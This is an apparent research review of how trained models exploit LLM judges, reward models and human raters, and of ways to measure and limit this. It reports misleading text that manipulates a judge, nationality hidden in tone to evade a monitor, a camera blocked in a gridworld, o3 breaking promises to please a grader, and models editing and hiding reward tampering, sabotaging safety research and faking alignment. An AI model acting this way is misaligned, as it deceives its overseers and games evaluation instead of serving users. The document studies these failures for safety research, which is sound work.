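Wang's judges had to answer "yes" or "no" immediately. A judge that first worked through the pictures problem could have found that 5 + 8 + 28 is 41. Liu and colleagues tested whether reasoning before scoring protects a judge on general instructions, which often have no correct answer to calculate.

Liu and colleagues had a reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, score a large set of answers, and trained Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give a score directly. The reasoning judges, mainly with 4 and 8 billion parameters, also learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning. Liu and colleagues then trained policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps and had the reference judge score the policies' outputs.

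Policies exploited the non-reasoning judges at every size. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

With the reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose along with the reward, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. A developer looking only at these curves would have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem.

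Liu and colleagues then read the outputs and found that one of the most successful policies, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had stopped doing what users asked. It gave unhelpful answers surrounded by text that misled the judge about how to grade them. They found this strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. It goes further than the pictures answer, which contained a mistake but no attempt to change the standard for judging it.

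The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. That placed this small model above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, and just below o3. On the benchmark's harder prompts, it scored only 39%. A policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of outputs used a similar strategy and scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on the harder prompts. Two Qwen policies trained in the same way did less well on the benchmark, so the strategy didn't emerge as strongly from every starting model.

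Liu and colleagues had seen manipulative outputs in preliminary runs, so they included rules against them in the reference judge's prompt. They then rewrote the prompt several times to target this particular strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

Better agreement with the reference judge doesn't explain the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning judges. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored about 88 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge about 86. When Liu and colleagues gave the non-reasoning judge grading criteria written by the reference judge, its agreement rose to 90, but policies still exploited it without earning high scores from the reference judge.

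Access to the reference judge's reasoning made the difference. When reasoning judges learned only from its scores, policies trained against them fooled them but not the reference judge. Perhaps a judge that imitates another judge's reasoning also acquires its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the imitator can fool the original too. The amount of reasoning also mattered. On average, the reference judge gave higher ratings to policies trained against judges that wrote about 980 tokens before scoring than to those trained against judges that wrote about 40 or 200.

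GPT-OSS-120B was also the stronger judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, where exploitation stayed low and steady. The tasks and training methods differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs ended by step 475, while the misleading strategy in Liu and colleagues' runs rose sharply only after about step 700. A judge that holds up for a few hundred steps may still have a weakness that a longer run would expose.

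### Exploits that work on more than one judge

If each judge had its own weaknesses, developers could train against one and check the results with another. Zhou tested this with grade-school mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated answers, judged them itself and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. Judges not used in training then scored its answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
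|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the judge used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

After training, every judge accepted more wrong answers, including those that had given the policy no feedback. A rule requiring unanimous approval from judges from three model families still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

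If the three judges had erred independently, they would have unanimously accepted about 497 of the wrong answers after training, but they accepted 581. Most of the unanimous mistakes would therefore have occurred even without correlation, because each judge accepted so many wrong answers. It is more telling that training on one judge's verdicts raised all three judges' error rates. Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, and training makes wrong answers look more plausible.

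The 4-billion-parameter judge could solve 93% of these problems itself, so a lack of mathematical ability wasn't the main problem. When it had to write down its own answer before assessing the proposed one, it accepted only about 1% of wrong answers.

These rates come from a deliberately difficult setting in which Zhou prevented the policy from reasoning, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. When policies could reason and got most problems right, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded their accuracy by only about 9 to 13 percentage points.

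An answer that fools one judge doesn't always fool another. Wang had a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge score the wrong answers that had fooled his Qwen judges. Those that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge had almost no extra success with the Llama judge, while those that had fooled the two stronger ones had some. Answers that fool a strong judge may rely less on one model's peculiarities. However, the number of cases is small, and some of the answers that fooled the strongest judge were actually correct.

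### How much is agreement between judges worth?

A second judge's approval is worth less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two judges each get 8% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64%, of cases. In general, with an error rate $e$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their errors, both are wrong with probability

$$e^2 + \rho\, e(1 - e)$$

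With a correlation of 0.56, that comes to 4.8%. When the judges agreed on a choice between two answers, they would then be wrong about 5% of the time, instead of less than 1%.

The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which three frontier models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with trusted labels. They were right about 92% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the small open models in the same study. But the frontier models' errors were much more strongly correlated, even though the models came from three different companies.

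To express this as a number of independent judges, Hossain and colleagues used a standard formula for $n$ judges with an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\bar\rho}$$

By this measure, the three frontier models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models, each with two different prompts, were equivalent to about 3.5. The small judges' greater independence didn't make up for their lower accuracy, as their majority vote was right only 60% of the time, compared with 93% for the frontier models. But on a separate set of 300 pairs about safety, the frontier models were right only 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

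Adding more judges soon stops helping, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\bar\rho$. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones and meant that no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. (Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are debatable.)

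Using a different kind of judge doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with "decision models", which grade faster and more cheaply. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to reason at length. The cause could be shared training data or an overly literal reading of the criteria, but human raters also disagreed on some cases.

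In Mahmoud and colleagues' reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each model agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. But on a different set of answers, which medical and scientific experts had also graded, the panel scored only about 80 out of 100 for matching the experts, no better than GPT-OSS-120B. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and experts disagree with one another to a similar extent. Still, the panel's near-unanimity is stronger evidence that the models are similar than that their grades are correct.

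Hossain and colleagues made the judges on a panel more independent by combining frontier models with small open ones. Adding five small judges to six frontier models doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority vote improved slightly, from 90% to 91.5%. But they tested the panel on a fixed set of responses, which no policy had optimized against it.

Zhou tried a panel of judges from all three families, rewarding the policy only when all of them accepted its answer. After training, the share of the policy's wrong answers that the panel unanimously accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while its accuracy did not change. The share accepted by a fourth judge, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was not used in the training, rose from 56% to 85%.

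## Can a policy change what its evaluator will reward later?

Training against a frozen judge can make a policy better at winning approval without changing the judge. But developers fit preference models to comparisons of the policy's own answers, so the answers it writes now help determine what a preference model will reward later. What a chatbot tells someone this month can also affect how they rate it next month.

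### Biases that come with good answers

A comparison between two answers records which one a rater preferred but not why. If a model's better answers happen to share an irrelevant habit, the raters' choices will favor the habit, and a preference model fitted to those choices may learn to reward it. *Alignment Tampering*, by Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, demonstrates this with a model built to have the problem.

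A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters was fine-tuned to respond to prompts containing the common phrase "can you" in one of two ways, equally often. One was an accurate, safe answer that kept mentioning AI, and the other was a bad answer that didn't mention it. GPT-4.1-mini wrote thousands of training examples of each kind, with instructions that the bad answers should tell the user to do something harmful, without any warning. After fine-tuning, the model used the word "AI" in 42% of its answers to prompts containing the phrase and in 12% of its other answers.

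Hahm and colleagues then put this model through a standard training process. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a training pair. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. When twenty people ranked answers to 1,000 prompts by the same criteria, the figures were similar, at 36% and 1.3%.

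The raters weren't choosing these answers because of the word "AI" itself. When two answers had similar content but only one mentioned AI, GPT-4.1 preferred the one that didn't 79% of the time. But the preference model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings learned the opposite preference, scoring the answer that mentioned AI higher 77% of the time.

Reinforcement learning against this preference model raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to 100%. The answers also got better, so a developer tracking only their quality would not have noticed the problem. Even without further training, picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised the share from 20% to 60%. The same selection method amplified all nine other biases that Hahm and colleagues tested, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola, and support for the model's own preservation.

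Part of this increase did not depend on changing the evaluator. Hahm and colleagues repeated the selection test with four preference models from other developers, which had learned nothing from this policy and preferred answers without the word when the content was similar. The bias still increased, because the policy's good answers tended to contain the word. They also used the tampered comparisons to train two clean models whose better answers had no link to the word. Mentions of AI rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. The tampered data can therefore pass the bias to a new model, but the effect was far smaller than in the model built to have the bias.

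None of the fixes they tried removed the bias while keeping the full gain in quality:

- They collected new comparisons from the trained policy and refitted the preference model, several times over. The bias grew much more slowly by the fifth round, but so did quality. By then nearly every answer mentioned AI, so the new pairs usually had the word on both sides and gave the preference model no further reason to favor it.
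- Two preference models designed to ignore irrelevant features, InfoRM and RRM, kept the bias to at most 59% and 67%. The resulting policies beat the original only 64% and 70% of the time. A third design, WARM, allowed the bias to reach 100%, and its policy won more than 90% of the time.
- A detector that looked for two distinct clusters of answers, one with higher rewards, had a false-positive rate of 56%.

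These failures partly reflect how Hahm and colleagues built the policy. It wrote few good answers without the word, so almost any method that rewarded quality would also have rewarded the word. An ordinary model can usually write a good answer with or without it, and comparisons between such answers would help a preference model learn that the word is irrelevant. When Hahm and colleagues made answers with and without the word equally good, the bias didn't grow.

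Even when biased answers were only marginally better, choosing the best of 16 tripled the bias, from 11% to 33%. Tampered pairs also had a large effect when they made up just 5% of an otherwise ordinary dataset. Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether normal training ever produces a strong enough link between quality and an unwanted habit to cause this.

### When the person changes

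*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person as having a different reward function in each state of mind. A state of mind includes anything that affects the person's ratings, such as beliefs, emotions and preferences. The AI's actions can change the person's state of mind.

In their simplest example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He rates the two actions as follows:

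| Bob's state of mind | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and rates each action as it happens. Over $H$ steps, doing nothing earns $10H$. Showing him conspiracy theories every time costs 100 at the first step and earns 100 at each later one:

$$-100 + 100(H - 1) = 100H - 200$$

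Over two steps, doing nothing earns a total rating of 20 from Bob, and showing him conspiracy theories earns 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100, and the gap grows with every further step. A system that maximizes Bob's total rating over three or more steps will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, although natural Bob would never want to see such content, even if he became a believer.

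Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana hates being nudged. Once she has exercised, she is energized and glad to have been nudged, even when she resisted. Many people would count only natural Bob's ratings in the first example but energized Diana's in the second. No rule based only on the ratings can do both, because the ratings are identical in the two examples.

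Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose ratings an AI system should maximize:

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in the views they started with |
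| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been at each step without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their judgment |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how they change | May allow little besides doing nothing |
| Myopic | The person now, for the next step only | Misses long-term harm, as with clickbait |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen in advance | Someone has to choose the version |
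| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Optimizing either real-time or final reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. With final reward, this happens even over a single step, because influenced Bob rates what he has just seen at 100, while natural Bob rates doing nothing at 10. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human feedback resembles optimizing final reward, since annotators rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

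The other objectives leave natural Bob alone, except for the privileged objective, where the result depends on the version chosen. But those that do also leave Diana on the couch, and most have other problems. Under initial reward, the AI would keep feeding conspiracy theories to a Bob who already believed them. Initial reward can also lead the AI to push people away from their starting preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, even at the cost of his happiness. The AI helps him become one, and he hates the life, but the AI keeps him at it because his earlier self would have approved.

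Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers in these examples to show that each objective can fail, so the numbers aren't evidence of how often real systems change people in this way. Adding up the ratings also assumes that a point from natural Bob is worth the same as a point from influenced Bob, which some philosophers dispute. Even if an AI system knew exactly how every version of Bob would rate every action, someone would still have to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate.

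### Rewards that the policy cannot influence

Even if someone decides what the evaluator should reward, the policy might change it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while acting to maximize it. In its example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent for advice. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child who has learned to value banking, and being a doctor is worth 1 to a child who has learned to value medicine. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" can ask the mother in order to learn the goal that yields more reward.

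Such an agent will even accept a guaranteed loss to get the goal it prefers. Suppose asking the mother loses the agent one point, whichever career turns out to be right. The agent still asks her, because it would get 9 points (10 − 1) that way and only 1 by asking the father. In a small simulation where both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. While the career was undecided, it could count half the value of the banker's money, so it went straight for the money.

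Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if it only discovers facts that the agent's actions can't change. In symbols, if $h$ is the history of what the agent has done and seen, and $\mu$ is one way the world might be, then

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The agent's actions can affect what it learns about the world, $P(\mu \mid h)$, but not which reward function is right in a given world, $P(R \mid \mu)$. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals the answer, and the process is uninfluenceable.

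A weaker condition, called *unriggable*, requires only that the agent can't shift the expected reward function in either direction. An agent can meet this condition and still manipulate its reward. Suppose a coin flip decides which side an agent plays in a chess game, and the agent is normally rewarded if that side wins. Before the flip, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the rewarded side, so the condition is met, but the agent can now earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

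*Counterfactual rewards* make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent maximize the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to pursue whatever goal people would have written in an envelope had they never switched it on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that doesn't change what people would have written. In the simulation, the default was to walk to the mother, so the agent's goal was whatever she would have said. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent went directly to the stethoscope that represented a medical career.

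Counterfactual rewards prevent an agent from choosing its own evaluator, but the designers still have to choose one, and the result depends heavily on the default they set. If the parents disagree, the designers have favored the mother by choosing a default that asks her. For Bob and Diana, a default of doing nothing gives the same result as the natural-shifts objective, which protects Bob and leaves Diana on the couch.

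Everitt and Hutter discuss another uninfluenceable design, *direct learning*, in which the agent treats the user's real goal as a hidden fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. The agent gains nothing by corrupting the feedback, because misleading evidence doesn't change the goal. But the designers must specify how feedback, including tampered feedback, relates to the goal, because the agent never observes the goal itself and so can't learn this relationship from experience. Counterfactual rewards avoid that difficulty, but they require the agent to predict accurately what people would have done in a situation that never happened.

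Both designs can require a lot of computation, and both can lead an agent to ignore a real correction. A direct learner may wrongly judge the correction uninformative, and a counterfactual agent may conclude that the user wouldn't have made it under the default policy. An agent may also gather information in undesirable ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to get a great deal right in advance. As a partial solution, Everitt and Hutter suggest having the agent plan as though nobody will change its learning process, so that it has no reason to resist a change.

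Protecting the evaluator would not have solved the whole problem Hahm and colleagues found, because the bias also grew with the four outside preference models.

### Giving no credit for later effects

Another approach lets a policy affect its later evaluations but doesn't reward it for doing so. In ordinary reinforcement learning on a task with several steps, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it. An early action that makes a later evaluation easier to pass is therefore worth learning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this credit. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At step $t$ of a task with $T$ steps, the two methods maximize

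$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + r^A_t$$

Here $r^A_t$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how the action turns out. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps whose value the overseer can recognize.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on two tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then a program that it had to run against those tests. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not how well they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very simple tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then a poor program that passed them. With MONA, the model earned a lower observed reward but did better on a separate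 set of high-quality tests. Both methods used the same scores and differed only in how they assigned credit.

In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but Farquhar and colleagues had set up the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the gap between a Welsh teacher's income and expenses favorably, but warned that an English teacher with identical finances had very little money to spare. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA model's accuracy barely changed.

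A third test used a gridworld in which a camera ended the game once it detected a box falling into a hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so that they could score with both. The MONA agent pushed in a single box, as intended.

These benefits depend on keeping outcomes out of the approval score. In one variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish each task and used the result as the approval score. The policy again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the frozen model used the hint to make more profitable decisions.

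MONA also prevents a policy from learning good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 in a 2016 game of Go. The move looked like a blunder to top players but helped the program win. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. Because of this limitation, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.

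Replacing a perfect overseer with a learned one can also make the agent behave as intended less often. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports that in the camera game, ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5% of the time, while the agent trained using MONA with perfect approval never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With the best learned overseer, the agent also never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. These were short pilot runs, so more training might narrow the gap.

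MONA doesn't help when a single action is enough to fool the evaluator, as with the pictures answer from Wang's run or a flattering reply. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the policy still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current action. The timing of the approval also matters, because Bob would approve of the conspiracy theories if he were asked only after seeing them.

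MONA would not have prevented the alignment tampering either, because the policy in that experiment never received credit for changing the preference model. Its answers still changed the preference model because the researchers used them as training data.

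## Does a model have to know about its grader in order to manipulate it?

Training reinforces whatever the evaluator accepts, so a model can manipulate an evaluator without knowing that it has one. Neither Wang's policy nor the one that biased its own preference data had any information about its evaluator.

But a large language model's training data usually includes a lot about how developers train and test models, so the model may be able to work out what its evaluator probably checks and tailor its answers to that. This matters most when the evaluator changes. If the developer installs a judge that rejects braces, a policy that has only learned to answer "{" loses its advantage, while a model that works out what each judge checks can adapt. Such a model may also behave differently if it concludes that nobody is checking.

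### Does reward become the goal?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward shapes a policy without automatically becoming its goal. On his account, the policy never sees the reward, which only sets the size and direction of each update. Training strengthens whatever computation produced the high-scoring answer, whether or not that computation involved any concept of reward.

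A system can learn to pursue something other than what earned it reward. In one experiment, an agent received reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run right rather than to seek the coin.

One can accept Turner's account of training and still expect a different result. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) argues that if training strengthens whatever leads to high scores, then working out what the evaluator wants is a strong candidate, because it raises scores on so many tasks. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task, each with its own flawed evaluator. A trick that fools one evaluator raises the reward on one kind of task, but a habit of asking what the current evaluator probably checks could raise it on all 100. The paper adds that models that better understand their own situation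 should find this habit with less training.

The two positions are compatible. Turner's argument implies that the habit must occur before training can strengthen it, which was also true of "{". The reply gives a reason to expect the habit to occur and then spread.

Højmark and colleagues call the automated process that scores a model its *grader*. They call a model more *reward-seeking* the more its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. ("Belief" here means only that the model treats a claim as true in what it writes and does.) The definition covers both a model that seeks approval as an end in itself and one that seeks it for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification.

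Reward-seeking is also different from reward hacking. A model that marks every difficult test to be skipped is reward hacking, but it may be following a narrow habit, without representing a grader at all. A reward-seeker may do exactly what its developers want as long as it expects the grader to reward that.

### Why not just read the model's reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some of that reasoning is about graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives an example from a version of OpenAI's o3 saved late in training. The prompt asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and returned 4.

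Written reasoning is a poor measure of what a model believes about its grader, though, because the model can act on a belief without mentioning it. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts they took such actions without writing about graders. When Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, it detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

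A model's reasoning can also overstate the grader's influence, since the model may discuss its grader at length and then do what it would have done anyway. To find out whether a model's belief about its grader affects its behavior, researchers have to change the belief and see whether the behavior changes.

The simplest way to test whether a model is seeking reward would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt. But a capable model may not believe the statement, or may recognize the test and pass it even though it is seeking reward. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users over the grader's stated preference because graders would reward that.

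### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs through further training. They fine-tuned it on invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts, that presented a false claim as true, using about 4,600 documents for each claim. The documents described what the grader or another party preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model had no behavior to imitate.

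Changing a single belief about the grader isn't enough to show that a model is trying to satisfy it. Suppose a model learns that its grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and starts using them. It may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In a pilot experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. It read that EU law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted them.

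The researchers therefore gave each copy of the model a pair of conflicting beliefs. One copy learned that the grader $G$ prefers some feature $f$ and that another party $D$ prefers the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is the share of outputs that have the feature, the *grader gap* is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than it follows the other party. A general liking for the feature raises both terms, so it mostly cancels out. The features were matters of taste: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The other party was the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented EU law.

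To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favored the party that the model had been trained to please. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favored the grader. That is plausible, but it means that a change in the gap is more trustworthy than the gap's absolute size. Documents that happened to be more convincing about one party would also distort the absolute size, but they could not explain why the same documents had a different effect later in training.

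### What happened to o3

The main experiment used four versions of o3, saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each version to cover every combination of parties, features and directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap between the grader and each other party grew as training went on. The gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less, so o3 was not simply becoming more responsive to anyone's preferences. The growth in the grader's gaps was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

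They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish the job without that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. This is how often each broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
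|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so for the style results the team compared the log-odds of each rate $R$, $\log \frac{R}{1-R}$, instead of raw percentages. On that scale the honesty gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2, so the starting rates alone don't explain the increase.

The 87% was close to the late version's rate before that version had read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task didn't make the model less honest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behavior. It was then honest 91% of the time, apparently because it expected honesty to score well, even though this went against what it had learned about its developer's wishes.

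In one transcript, which the team chose because it is striking, the late version recalled that the leadership treats any broken promise as a failure. It reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which an honest answer would fail, then made the promise and broke it. The late version was also sensitive to the grader in a second task, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences.

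Reward hacking had a similar effect on other models. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks where they learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues tested both models before and after that training. For the choice between comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi. Redwood already had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so these models had learned something broader than how to do that.

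This is the best available evidence that training can produce reward-seeking, but it comes with several limits:

- The trend over training comes from a single run of one family of models, and none of the saved versions had been through safety training.
- Most of the tasks were short pieces of programming. A model might respond to graders there and ignore them in conversation.
- The method compares the grader only with the parties the researchers chose. Something else, such as OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave, might have more influence than any of them.
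- It took many attempts to get the documents to work. If a new model showed no gap, the cause could be a lack of reward-seeking or documents that hadn't changed its beliefs.
- Fine-tuning may change more than the intended belief, and a more capable model might notice that someone had implanted it.

The experiment also can't show whether the late version of o3 valued the grader's approval for its own sake or had only learned to use it as a guide to what to do next, so it doesn't refute Turner.

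### From flattery to editing the reward

If learning to hack makes models more sensitive to graders in general, then milder habits such as sycophancy might lead to worse ones. Carson Denison and colleagues ran an early test of this idea in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The first rewarded it for echoing a user's political views, and a later one for altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. At the end, they gave the model access to a copy of its training code, including the function that calculated its reward, but they never trained it to edit that function.

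The model trained on the series of tasks tampered in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and hid the tampering in seven of them. The same study's purely helpful model never tampered in 100,000 trials, though it would have done so about 137 times at that rate. The series of tasks therefore made a real difference, although the effect was small.

The result is weaker evidence that flattery by itself leads to tampering. The team found that models that had learned to flatter went on to alter checklists, and models that had learned to do that went on to edit their reward. The setting was also artificial, because the researchers told the model that it was in training and gave it a hidden scratchpad for making plans. When they later trained away its sycophancy, tampering fell substantially but didn't disappear, so the habits were at least connected. Ordinary harmlessness training made no significant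 difference to tampering.

In 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published a more realistic experiment, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from Claude's development. In the main runs, every task had a loophole, and most were too hard for the model to solve honestly. All of their measures of misbehavior rose sharply when the model learned to cheat, IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports. Among other things, the model began sabotaging safety research and pretending to share its developers' aims, though neither had earned any reward. When it had to build a tool for detecting misalignment, it built a weak one, according to The Decoder.

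Standard training on human feedback then made the model behave well in conversation but not in programming. This would happen if the model had learned what gets rewarded in conversation, but also if good behavior had failed to carry over from one kind of task to another.

The team had more success when it changed the training instructions to explicitly permit cheating. The model still cheated, but The Decoder reports that it became less misaligned in other ways. So cheating can't be the whole cause of the wider misbehavior. Part of the cause seems to be that training had rewarded the model for something it understood to be forbidden.

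Not every model generalizes like this. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole, and found it harder than expected to get models to learn to cheat. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the group suspects that Qwen3 models tend not to carry the habit from one problem to another. OpenAI's gpt-oss models carried it over much more readily, which fits the large change Højmark and colleagues saw in gpt-oss-120b. How far a habit of cheating spreads may therefore depend as much on the model as on the reward.

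### Do newer models cheat less?

In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests by Gray Swan, which also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its reward-hacking test places a model in 25 scenarios and measures how often it cheats. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% and 18.6% for two of Google's Gemini 4 models.

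*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Google also improved between generations, as its earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash had cheated in 62.8% of runs. But the improvement isn't universal, since xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%.

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions, such as making unauthorized transactions or getting around controls, in realistic office and web-browsing tasks.

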